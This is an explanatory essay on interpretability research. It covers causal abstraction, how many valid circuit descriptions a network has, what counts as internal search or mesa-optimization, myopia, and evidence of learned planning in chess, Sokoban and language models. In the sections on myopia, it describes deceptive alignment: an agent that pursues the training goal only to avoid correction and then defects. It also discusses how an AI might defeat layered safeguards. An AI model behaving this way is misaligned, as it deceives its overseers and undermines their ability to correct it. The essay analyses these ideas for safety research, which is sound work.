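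A perfect score is 1. When there are only two possible outputs, a score of 0.5 may be no better than guessing.

In larger networks, information is usually spread over many units. Researchers therefore apply an invertible function, called an alignment map, to a layer's activations, swap some of the resulting coordinates, and convert back. Distributed alignment search trains the map, without changing the network, so that the swapped runs give the outputs the algorithm predicts. Most studies allow only linear maps, such as rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity.

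### When the mapping does the work

Without that restriction, the test excludes almost nothing. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task, in the sense that some alignment map gives a perfect score on every interchange intervention. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
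- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The second assumption explains most of the result. If different inputs always produce different activations, a layer's activations identify the input, and a flexible enough map can work like a lookup table. For each input, it puts the value of the algorithm's variable in one coordinate and the remaining information in the others. A swap creates a new combination of coordinates, which the map can convert into activations that lead to whatever output the algorithm predicts, so the map carries out the algorithm rather than the network.

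Sutter and colleagues also tried this on a task with two rival algorithms. The input consists of six short vectors. Write p for "the first two match", q for "the middle two match" and r for "the last two match". The correct output is

(p AND q) OR (q AND r) = q AND (p OR r).

An algorithm that follows the left side computes two ANDs and combines them. One that follows the right side computes q and "p OR r" and combines those. The two algorithms give the same output for every input, so behavioural tests can't distinguish them, but their intermediate variables differ. The researchers trained some networks to use each algorithm, by including swaps in training that forced chosen units in the second layer to hold that algorithm's intermediate variables. They then froze each network and searched that layer for both algorithms.

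| Algorithm trained into the network | Linear map, same algorithm | Linear map, rival algorithm | Non-linear map, either algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p AND q) OR (q AND r) | about 1 | about 0.75 | nearly 1 |
| q AND (p OR r) | about 1 | about 0.65 | about 1 |

Linear maps identified the right algorithm, while non-linear maps fitted both algorithms. The training had placed each variable in particular units, where a linear map could easily find it. Ordinary training does not guarantee this, so the linear maps' success may not carry over to ordinarily trained networks.

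High scores on untrained networks are even harder to accept as evidence of an algorithm. Small networks with random weights scored above 0.8 with non-linear maps on a version of the B₁ and B₂ task that compares vectors. Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia, a family of open language models, on sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". Randomly initialised Pythia models cannot do this, yet non-linear maps aligned them perfectly with an algorithm that can.

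When the researchers tested the maps on names that had not appeared in the maps' training data, they found no alignment for the untrained model, while the fully trained model still scored perfectly. Requiring a map to work on new kinds of input therefore removes some spurious fits. It may not rule out rival algorithms, since both algorithms in the vector task also fitted inputs held out from training.

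### Counting the descriptions of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed exclusive or (XOR). The researchers listed every circuit, meaning a part of the network that connects inputs to outputs, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly when they removed the rest of the network. On average, each circuit's units could be read as logic gates in 535.8 consistent ways, giving about 45,500 descriptions in total. This count excludes descriptions that differ only in which value stands for 0 and which for 1, the kind of relabelling that turns an AND gate into an OR gate.

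They then worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that passed the interchange test. Even after discarding redundant mappings, they found 159 perfect ones, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of descriptions rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. None of the networks had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the counts, at least up to four gates, so models that have to do many things with the same units may have fewer valid descriptions.

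The totals exaggerate the disagreement, because the same algorithm in two places counts as two descriptions, and so do circuits that differ by a single unit. Also, a circuit that can compute XOR on its own may not be the one that produces the output in the intact network. But neither objection applies to the finding that two different algorithms passed the interchange test perfectly on the intact network.

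Evidence from larger models is mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that several circuits fit the same behaviour in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but that these circuits implement identical functions. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports alternative circuits that are not functionally interchangeable. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), alternatives were common when a language model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. For safety, whether the alternatives do different things matters more than how many there are, because circuits that do the same thing with different units can all support the same safety claim.

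### Asking whether two networks share a description

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, accept that a network can have many descriptions. Instead of looking for the right one, they ask whether two networks have the same interpretation, which they can investigate without knowing what it is. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. The distance between interpretations A₁ and A₂ is

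d(A₁, A₂) = d_H(Π₁⁻¹(A₁), Π₂⁻¹(A₂)).

Here Π₁ and Π₂ are the permitted classes of mappings, and Π₁⁻¹(A₁) is the set of implementations of A₁ under mappings in Π₁. The Hausdorff distance d_H is the greatest distance from any member of either set to the other set.

Nobody can list every implementation, so Sun and Toneva estimate whether two networks share an interpretation. They alter parts of one network that don't affect its behaviour on the task, to make a variant with the same interpretation. They check whether the original's activations are closer to the variant's or to the second network's, and repeat the comparison with the two networks' roles reversed. If the networks share an interpretation, the variant should be closer only about half the time, and the score is near 1. If the variant is always closer, the score is 0.

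They tested the method on six hand-built algorithms for checking whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. The four sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the two counting algorithms. On sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi, Pythia and GPT-2 models averaged 0.13 with each other, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. Earlier studies had also found different circuits in the two families.

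If this method works at scale, researchers could study a small model and apply the results to a larger one that shares its interpretation. But the method requires knowing which parts of a network are irrelevant to a task, and for the language models, that information came from the earlier circuit studies. The answer also depends on which mappings are allowed. If every mapping is allowed and the interpretation specifies only outputs, any network with those outputs implements it.

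### Ways to narrow the choice

Allowing only linear maps blocks the lookup-table construction. Sutter and colleagues found some support for this restriction in a Pythia model, where the scores of linear maps roughly followed the model's own accuracy during training, while the most flexible maps scored almost perfectly throughout. But they could not turn this into a formal argument, and they cite evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly, such as the days of the week, which are arranged in a circle.

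Linear maps can also find mechanisms that do not exist. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that is −1 when a sentence's subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it affects nothing. But a linear map can define a coordinate halfway between this neuron and the activation direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Copying that coordinate from a sentence about a woman into one about a man raises the neuron by 1 and shifts the activations by 1 along the verb direction. If the shift is large enough, "is" becomes "are", and gender appears to control the verb's number. In experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, distributed alignment search with linear maps found false features of this kind.

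Preferring simpler explanations does not reliably narrow them to one. Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation, and they ask why one extra unit should rule out an entirely different account. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to weigh an alignment map's complexity against its score.

Another option is to require that intermediate steps match as well as outputs. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines an explanation as faithful to the extent that the intermediate activations it gives for each layer match the model's own. This excludes an algorithm that produces the same outputs by different steps. But a variable such as "p OR r" is a truth value and a layer's activations are a list of numbers, so comparing them still requires a mapping.

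Méloux and colleagues also consider dropping the requirement that a network have a single correct description. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. Having several descriptions of a network may be just as harmless if they all predict its behaviour and let people control it. It becomes a safety problem when the descriptions make different predictions for untested inputs.

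A safety argument can guard against this by using only claims that hold under every admissible description. In the vector task, both algorithms imply that if the middle two vectors differ, the other comparisons cannot change the output. Only one implies that the network computes "p OR r" along the way, so an argument that admits both cannot rely on that step. This seems the best reply for safety purposes, since nobody has to decide which description is correct. It still requires limiting the mappings. If every mapping is admissible, the theorem implies that nearly every algorithm for the task is too, and few claims hold under all of them except those about which inputs lead to which outputs. Claims about the units themselves, such as "setting this activation to zero never changes the output", also hold, because they need no mapping.

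### Claims that no description of some kind fits

Many safety claims are claims of absence, such as "the network runs no internal search", and these are especially sensitive to the choice of mappings. Geiger and colleagues describe a second small system that shows why. It computes the same function as the B₁ and B₂ algorithm, but with different internal variables. D₁ is 1 if the first two inputs match, and D₂ is the final answer, which the output copies.

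Suppose a description may read only one variable at a time. Then the claim "something here stores whether the first two inputs match" is true, because D₁ does. The claim "nothing here stores whether the last two inputs match" is also true. If we also permit a recoding, we can keep D₁ and replace D₂ with a new variable that is 1 when D₁ and D₂ are equal and 0 otherwise. This recoding is invertible, the new variable always equals B₂, and interventions on the recoded system have exactly the effects that the B₁ and B₂ algorithm predicts. The claim of presence is still true, but the claim of absence is now false, although nothing in the system has changed.

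One fitting description is enough to show that a mechanism is present, and permitting more mappings cannot change that. A claim that the mechanism is absent has to hold for every permitted mapping, including those nobody has thought of, so permitting more may refute it. Removing mappings can make a claim of presence false, but whoever found the fitting description knows which mapping it relies on.

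A search can also fail because the map is too small, so failure is weak evidence that an algorithm is absent. In the vector version of the B₁ and B₂ task, Sutter and colleagues looked for an algorithm that begins by copying the first vector. Its score stayed around 0.5, even with non-linear maps. But no two of 1,280,000 sampled inputs produced the same hidden activations, so the activations apparently still contained the information about the first vector. A map trained on 1,000 examples scored above 0.99 on those examples. The researchers concluded that their map had probably been too small to fit the full training set.

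## What counts as internal search

The claim that a network runs no internal search is only as precise as its definition of search. The usual starting point is *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which calls a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Training is itself such a search, because it moves through possible weights towards ones that score better. If training produces a network that also searches, the network is a mesa-optimizer (from a Greek word for "below"), and the criterion it uses to pick outputs is its mesa-objective. The mesa-objective may differ from the training objective, because training scores only the outputs.

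Under this definition, whether something optimizes depends on its internal structure, not its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. If only behaviour counted, everything would have an objective, since everything perfectly achieves the objective of behaving as it does. "Runs no internal search" therefore looks like a claim about mechanism, at least if "objective" can be understood without content.

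In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger explained why search matters for safety. When a system selects its output from a large space, the selection criterion becomes "an objective of sorts", because so much selection goes into satisfying it. Hubinger and colleagues conceded in 2019 that nobody had a general and precise definition of an optimizer, and that they did not know whether search was necessary, or even sufficient, for a system to pursue a coherent objective.

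### The parts of a search

The definition bundles several requirements that an investigator could look for separately:

- Candidate generation. The network represents options that it does not go on to choose. In a chess network, some activations would stand for a knight move even on turns when the network plays something else.
- Scoring. Each candidate gets a value that depends on how well it does by the objective. Changing what the network predicts will follow from the knight move should change that move's score. If the objective is explicit, an identifiable part of the network computes such scores for many different candidates.
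- Selection. Raising a candidate's score above the others by intervention makes the network output that candidate.
- Horizon. This is how far ahead the effects that enter the score can lie. The 2019 definition sets no horizon, so a search for the best next word counts as much as a search for the best ten-year plan. A safety claim about "distant outcomes" has to set one.

A learned search may not have clearly separate parts. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) observes that textbook algorithms generate candidate solutions, evaluate them and refine the results, whereas people often search over something other than solutions. Chess masters remember positions by treating groups of pieces as units, which stops helping when the pieces are placed at random. They also look for threats, because any good plan has to deal with them. Someone planning a long trip can settle on booking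 a flight and getting to the airport before considering the exact destination.

A network that narrows its options through compression and constraints might never represent a complete candidate plan. If cutting 2ᴺ possibilities down to one counts as N bits of optimization, compression and constraints could account for most of those bits before the network compares any options. An investigator who looked only for complete plans would then miss the search.

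Most language models are transformers, which process information through a fixed number of layers in each forward pass (one run of the network from input to output). NicholasKees and janus point out that this limits the number of sequential steps in a pass. A layer also cannot pass its results back to itself, so a network that needs the same scoring procedure at five stages has to learn it in five places. These limits are evidence against a long tree search within one pass, but not against a short or approximate one.

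### Five hard cases

| Case | Candidates | Scoring | Selection | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search program | many | yes | yes | as far as the tree and its evaluations reach |
| Grandmaster with one second to move | one or a few | slight | slight | long, but built into habits |
| Image classifier | a fixed list of classes | yes | yes | none |
| Lookup table distilled from a planner | none | none | none | inherited from the planner |
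| Loop of model calls | yes, across calls | yes, across calls | yes, in the loop | set by how the loop scores |

A tree search program for chess explores possible continuations, often with a neural network to suggest moves and evaluate positions. The program has every component of search, but people wrote the code that does the searching. The network inside it may not search, so it can be true that the program searches but false that the network does. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that building in a search by hand might even reduce how much a network benefits from learning its own.

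Beren's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation* distinguishes direct optimisers, which work out a good answer while they run, from amortised optimisers, which evaluate a function they have already learned. The essay treats these as two ends of a spectrum, with people somewhere between them. A chess grandmaster with one second to move is near the amortised end. There is no time to search a tree of possible moves, so the move comes mostly from habits that years of slower calculation have shaped. It may still serve a plan that pays off twenty moves later.

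An image classifier scores every class and outputs the one with the highest score, but hardly anyone would say it was searching. NicholasKees and janus discuss a different resemblance to search, in which the classifier narrows a huge range of possible images to a single class. That narrowing happens across inputs. On any one run, the network receives one image and doesn't try out alternatives. Its scores also measure how well each label fits the image, not what would happen if the network gave that label. A definition of search that required only scoring and selection would therefore include nearly every classifier. This one is excluded because it generates no candidates and has no horizon.

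The lookup table is the most awkward case for safety. Suppose someone runs a planner on a million situations and stores its answers in a table. Hubinger and colleagues say that a model which learns the right output for each input independently can never be a mesa-optimizer, and the table generates, scores and selects nothing when it runs. But in those million situations it does exactly what the planner would do, including anything harmful. It has no answer for any other situation.

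In the last case, one call to a language model proposes plans, further calls grade them, and a few lines of ordinary code keep the best. The loop has every component of a search, even if no single call runs one. A reader of *Malign generalization without internal search* made a comparison with ants, which search collectively whether or not any single ant does. The collective search can fail when the ants follow one another in a circle, called a death spiral, and this failure is far from obvious from the rules each ant follows. Similarly, the claim that "the model runs no internal search" could be true of every forward pass without ruling out search in a product that runs the model in a loop, or that lets it write out its reasoning and read it back.

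### Why a wider definition does not help

*Searching for Searching for Search*, a reply to NicholasKees and janus, tries to define search broadly enough to cover every kind. It compares three methods that differ in where they start, how many options they hold and how they update them. "Babble and prune" generates options at random and uses the best to guide the next batch. Gradient descent, the usual method for training networks, keeps a single option and modifies it repeatedly. Binary search starts with every option and discards half at each step. A definition that covers all three, as well as searches over outcomes or intermediate points, is roughly "repeatedly revise sets of options until one action remains". The essay calls its own version of this definition useless for finding search in a network.

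It proposes looking instead for substeps of search, such as generating, evaluating, comparing, eliminating or merging options, which have tighter definitions. Finding one would be evidence of a larger search. This approach is more useful for showing that search is present than that it is absent, because a network might evaluate options only to classify images, and merging two options can be equivalent to modifying one and eliminating the other. For a claim of absence, the practical course is to claim only that the network lacks a narrower kind of search, with a stated minimum number of candidates and a stated horizon.

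Even a narrow definition of internal search has borderline cases. Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* distinguishes selection, in which a process can try many options and compare them, from control, in which it gets only one path through the world and has to steer as it goes. A thermostat is a controller, but the reply to NicholasKees and janus notes that someone could also describe it as searching over two options, "up" and "down".

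### Harm without search

Demski mainly objects that the 2019 definition includes selection and leaves out control. Plants do complicated things in complicated surroundings without any apparent representation of a target. A guided missile may track its target with a simple model of the world and steer by formula. If so, it has no goal in the 2019 sense, though it is still dangerous. Demski thinks a powerful controller with no search inside might be severely misaligned, though it would not explicitly plan to turn on its makers.

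*Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow* goes further and argues that people don't meet the definition. It suggests that the brain usually considers at most three or four alternatives when making a decision, after heuristics have done most of the selection. There is also little reason to think that the brain compares those alternatives against an explicit objective function. If people are dangerous and are not mesa-optimizers, a system can be dangerous without being one.

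The essay's other example is a network that moves through a maze of keys and chests. Each key opens one chest, and only opening chests earns reward. During training, keys are scarce and chests common, so going to the nearest key is an excellent policy. When keys are common and chests scarce, the same policy wastes time collecting keys that open nothing. Langosco and colleagues later trained agents in this game and found that they did collect too many keys. The network can fail this way without search. It can follow a wall until a key comes into view and then walk to it. It selects only at the output, where it takes the move with the highest number, as in the image classifier.

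Other failures fit the same description. *Malign generalization without internal search* describes a hypothetical lunar lander that switches between heuristics for firing its thrusters. If the landing pad was always red in training, the heuristics may depend on where the red ground is, and the lander could then land skilfully on the wrong patch of red. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, an agent has to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and it learns to do so by following an expert bot. When the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it anyway, although it could observe the negative reward. Saying that the agent follows whatever bot is there fully describes this failure.

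The definition would cover the lander if an optimizer's objective could change from one situation to another. But then any program would count as optimizing something, and the bottle cap would qualify again.

### What search adds

Defenders of the focus on search can accept all these examples and still say that search makes a particular kind of harm much more likely. One participant in the discussion of *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow* compares three prisoners. Carol would walk through an open door but never thinks about escape. Alice thinks about nothing else. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the remaining hour working on a breakout. The prison has five layers of security, each 90% reliable. Carol stays inside with probability

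1 − 0.1⁵ = 99.999%,

because all five layers would have to fail by coincidence. For Alice and Bob this calculation is worthless, since either will try to arrange for all five to fail at once. Bob resembles Carol in nearly everything he does, but for the architect he belongs with Alice.

This is a good argument, and it makes it harder to support a claim that a network does no internal search. Showing that heuristics produce 96% of the network's behaviour would not help if search produces the rest. The argument also implies that if such a claim succeeds, safeguards that assume independent failures are much more trustworthy around that network, because it cannot look for ways to combine the failures. They are still not fully trustworthy, because a table distilled from an escape planner would also defeat them if the planner had considered the same prison.

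The other reason for concern is that some kinds of search can handle novel situations. NicholasKees and janus worry about general-purpose search. Unlike a heuristic that only works for finding keys, this kind of search takes its target as an input, finds features of a new problem that make the problem easier, and breaks it into subproblems while the search runs.

Hubinger and colleagues offer a small model of why varied tasks might favour search. Suppose training can supply P bits of optimization, and there are N kinds of situation, each needing a completely different policy. A network that can do x bits of searching on the spot costs f(x) bits to find, and training spreads what remains over all N situations. Each situation then gets

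(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in total. To take invented numbers, let P be 1,000 and f(x) be 10x. With five kinds of situation, heuristics alone give each one 200 bits, while putting everything into search gives 100. With a hundred kinds, heuristics give 10 bits each and search still gives 100.

The model overstates the advantage of search, because real situations overlap and a heuristic learned in one often works in another. Search also takes computing time on every run, and a network with a fixed amount of that time may do better to use it on good heuristics. Hubinger and colleagues expect pressure for short programs to favour mesa-optimizers and pressure for fast programs to disfavour them.

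A network without internal search could still cause serious harm, so the claim that a network lacks internal search does not by itself satisfy Hubinger's condition that every acceptable model be safe. The claim could support the narrower conclusion that the network will not devise a new plan against safeguards its training never prepared it for, but only if no loop around the network does the searching.

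### Restricting the horizon instead

Myopia limits the horizon of a search and not the search itself. A myopic network may search as widely as it likes, provided that effects beyond the current step or episode do not enter the score. In reinforcement learning, an agent typically maximises a discounted sum of rewards,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀ is the reward now and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. *Open Problems with Myopia* calls an agent time-limited myopic when this rate is zero, which leaves only r₀.

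Hubinger's interest in myopia came from deceptive alignment, in which a network with the wrong objective performs well in training because it expects to pursue that objective later. Hubinger and colleagues list three conditions for it. The network's objective must extend across updates to its weights, it must be able to model the objective that training selects for, and it must expect the threat of modification to end.

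In the paper's example, an agent moves on a three-by-three grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. There are five episodes, and only the first two are training. If the agent goes to B in the first episode, training changes its objective and it never reaches B again. If it goes to A in both training episodes, it keeps its objective and can reach B in the remaining three. An agent that counted only the current episode would go straight to B, where its makers could see the problem and correct it.

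In *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (2019), Hubinger, writing as evhub, proposed checking for myopia directly, because inspecting a model might settle the matter without testing every input. (Corrigibility is, roughly, a system's openness to correction.) He compared myopia to a "stop-gradient", an instruction in training software that lets a calculation use a quantity but prevents optimization from working through it. A myopic agent could predict next week and still not choose today's answer for its effect on next week. Hubinger thought such one-way restrictions might be fairly common. For example, an agent with preferences about the world revises its beliefs to match the world, but has no reason to act to make those beliefs true.

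He did not think myopia was enough. The task itself has to be safe, and training has to deal with undisguised misalignment by other means. A myopic search could also find a policy that is not myopic, so the policy has to be myopic too.

Two commenters on the essay thought myopia was the wrong kind of safety condition. TurnTrout argued that deception comes from an incentive to gain power and defect later, so a better condition would penalise an agent for becoming more able to achieve its objective. Demski objected that a system with a one-second horizon would consume all the world's resources in the first half-second if that helped it in the second. A short horizon is safe only if nothing terrible can happen within it, and nobody knows how short it would have to be. Demski also compared altering a system's objective to keep it out of trouble to trying to confine something cleverer than its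 guards.

evhub replied that the answer depends on the task. If a model's job is to imitate a person who can consult the model, a non-myopic version might output a blank page, because that makes the person easier to predict next time. A myopic version would just imitate as well as it could, so there the restriction improves performance. This answers the worry that myopia makes systems less useful. It leaves Demski's half-second untouched, except where the task gives the system no reason to want resources.

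*Open Problems with Myopia* adds cases in which a short horizon does not prevent the equivalent of deception. In one, an agent can press a button that gives it a reward of 1 now but reduces its reward in the next episode by 10. A myopic agent, which cares only about the present episode, should press it, but may hold back if it reasons that its predecessor thinks exactly as it does. If it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, and it ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, it gets 0.

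Uncertainty can have the same effect. If pressing instead takes 10 from every agent after step 1,000, an agent that thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is past step 1,000 has a selfish reason not to press. An agent might behave well for a similar reason, but only as long as it is unsure whether it is in training or deployment.

The essay also distinguishes myopic training, which rewards only immediate results, from myopic cognition. The safety argument depends on myopic cognition, which nobody has precisely defined. Behaviour cannot show that an agent's cognition is myopic, because every sequence of actions fits some myopic utility function. An agent that never presses the button may be patient, or it may have a myopic preference for leaving buttons alone. To tell these apart, an investigator would have to find out which predicted events can change the agent's choice.

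## Evidence of internal search, and what would show its absence

The most direct way to find out which predicted events affect a network's choice is to look for the predictions inside it and change them. This has been done mainly with networks that play games, because researchers know the best moves in advance and can look for them in the activations. Some of these networks compute future moves before choosing the present one, but it is much harder to show that a network does not do this.

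### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a tree search written by programmers. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the tree search. The network picks a move in one forward pass through 15 layers. It keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could ask which squares mattered. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. They count each player's turn as a move, so the "third move" is the first player's next turn after the opponent's reply.

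The first test replaced the activations on one square with those from a run on a slightly changed position, such as one with a piece removed. Doing this in layer 10 to the third move's destination square lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any unrelated square averaged 0.55.

They also found a component that carries information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. Setting just one number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, cut the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could read the third move from the network's activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

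This is good evidence that a future move affects the present choice, but it does not show that the network compares alternatives. Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line in each puzzle and left open whether the network compares it with others. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the network considers several lines and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead.

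The network can also find the winning move and then play something else. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move it would play if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the right move but the final output did not. Look-ahead worked much as usual in these puzzles, and a probe could still read the third move with up to 79% accuracy. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the last layers usually replaced them with a quiet move. When the researchers shifted the activations to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

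An internal search can be present, and even affect the probabilities of moves, without determining the network's output. Showing that the output doesn't follow the results of a search is therefore not enough to show that the search is absent, and a modest change to the network's activations may be enough to make the output follow those results.

### How a Sokoban agent builds a plan

The most fully described case comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets on a small grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agents in these studies have three layers, which they run three times before each move, and a memory that carries over from one move to the next. Their designers gave them no model of the game, so they learned any planning they do from reward.

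Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to read, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either reading could also be "never". Together, the readings usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

To test whether the agent used these routes, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They altered the activations to mark the squares on the short route as "never" and the start of the long route as part of the plan. The table gives the share of levels in which the agent switched to the long route. The controls used directions from random probes.

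| Layer altered | Agent walks the long way | Random control | Agent pushes the box the long way | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Bush and colleagues also made the agent stand still for the first five steps of a level. Its internal plan became a better predictor of its later actions, as one would expect if it was searching. The evidence that the agent evaluates plans is weaker, because it consists of examples in which the agent seems to extend a promising route, find it blocked and replace it.

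Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then found much of the mechanism in the weights of an agent of the same design. Its memory consists of 96 channels, each of which is a grid with one number per square. In 59 of them, which the researchers call path channels, a high number on a square means that a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction. The agent builds its plan roughly as follows:

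1. Small patterns of weights, called kernels, respond to boxes, targets and the agent, and activate path channels on the squares next to them.
2. Plan-extension kernels lengthen these segments by activating the next square in the same direction. Some work forwards from the boxes and others work backwards from the targets.
3. Weaker kernels let a route turn a corner, so routes tend to turn only when they can't continue straight.
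4. Walls and other obstacles put negative numbers into the path channels, which stops the extension.
5. The extension kernels also carry negative numbers back along a blocked route. This erases its last few steps and lets an alternative emerge.
6. If two directions compete on one square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.
7. Other channels read the plan at the agent's own square and pass the next move to the output.

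Some channels hold plans for later. If two boxes will cross the same square at different times, a long-term channel stores the plan for the second crossing until the first is over, and the competition in step 6 does not affect the stored plan.

Interventions support this account. Erasing the information that the path channels had stored from earlier moves cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the weights through which "down" and "right" suppress each other, both routes stayed active. When they strengthened the extension kernels by a factor of 1.4, an agent trained only on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 level.

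Changing path channels directly also redirected the agent more reliably than using probes. For agent movement, it succeeded 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for probes. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes had partly relied on channels that merely correlated with the plan.

The researchers conclude that the agent is a mesa-optimizer. It certainly generates candidate routes and selects among them, with a horizon that can reach the end of the level. It is less clear whether it scores them by an explicit objective. The activations in the path channels work somewhat like scores, but they leave out the per-step penalty used in training. The agent prefers short routes mainly because a short route connects a box to a target sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. A search for a number representing route length would have found nothing, even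 though the agent tends to choose the shorter route.

### Readable plans and active plans in language models

Looking for plans is harder in a language model, because a text seldom has one best continuation. Rhyme is a convenient exception. Jack Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line ending in "grab it" and found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active before the model began the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature changed the second line.

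Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned this example into a general test for planning. They look for a feature that promotes a particular later token (a word or part of a word) well before the model writes it. Suppressing the feature must change the next token and at least one token in between, and must remove the later token from the output. If the feature matters only immediately before the later token appears, they call the behaviour improvisation.

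On the "grab it" poem, the small model Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit" and showed no planning by this test. It sometimes planned when writing code. In one task, it had to sort pairs by their second element, which Python numbers 1. A feature for that "1" was already active several tokens earlier, when the model was about to write a comma. Suppressing the feature made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed.

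Of 60 programming tasks that the model solved, the test classified 13 as planning, 11 as improvisation, and 36 as neither. Some cases were ambiguous because the later token was already in the prompt, or because suppressing the feature produced nonsense. The researchers found no rule for when the model plans, and it could switch between planning and improvising within a single task.

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, avoided probes because a probe can do computation of its own, which makes it unclear how much of the result was in the network. They compressed groups of activations into a small set of codes and measured how much one code reveals about another. For codes A and B, this mutual information is

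I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))],

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. It is zero if the codes are independent.

Researchers trained small models on several tasks. When the models continued sentences in an artificial grammar, the activations on the prompt carried the most information about the next token, and about a fifth as much about the tenth token after that. When the models had to find a path through a graph, the information stayed high for later steps and sometimes peaked there, as if the model had worked backwards from the destination.

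Each graph had two correct paths and a decoy. With paths of four nodes, models trained on ordinary next-token prediction carried 7.6 times as much information about the correct path they did not take as about the decoy. With six nodes, the ratio fell to 1.45. A search that generates candidates would be expected to leave such traces of unused options. But the researchers did not alter the traces, so they can't rule out that the models never used them.

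Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, show why this gap matters. They distinguish two properties of a position in the text:

- A planning-compatible representation is one from which a probe can read the coming rhyme much better than it can from other positions.
- A causally active planning site is one where swapping in activations from a run with a different rhyme pushes the output towards that rhyme.

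One study tested three families of open models (Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3) on rhyming couplets. In the largest model of each family, probes could decode the coming rhyme at the line break. But swapping the activations there had a substantial effect only in Gemma-3-27B, where 63% of completions switched to the other rhyme at the best layer. The effect was close to zero at every layer in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, which kept relying on the last word of the first line.

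One explanation is that the line break draws information from the rhyming word and nothing later uses it. The 63% from the swaps comes from only five pairs of prompts, with a 95% interval of 48% to 78%. The experiment also covered only two positions, so the other models could still form a plan somewhere in the second line.

### Why a failed probe is weak evidence of absence

An investigator learns even less from a probe that finds nothing, because a probe can only find what it was trained to look for. Jenner and colleagues left out puzzles that Leela got wrong because, even if the network had looked ahead along some other line, they would not have known which line to look for. Checking whether a model is searching for a way around its safeguards poses the same difficulty, since probably nobody would have thought of the plan beforehand. Like an alignment map, a probe can also fail because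 it is too small.

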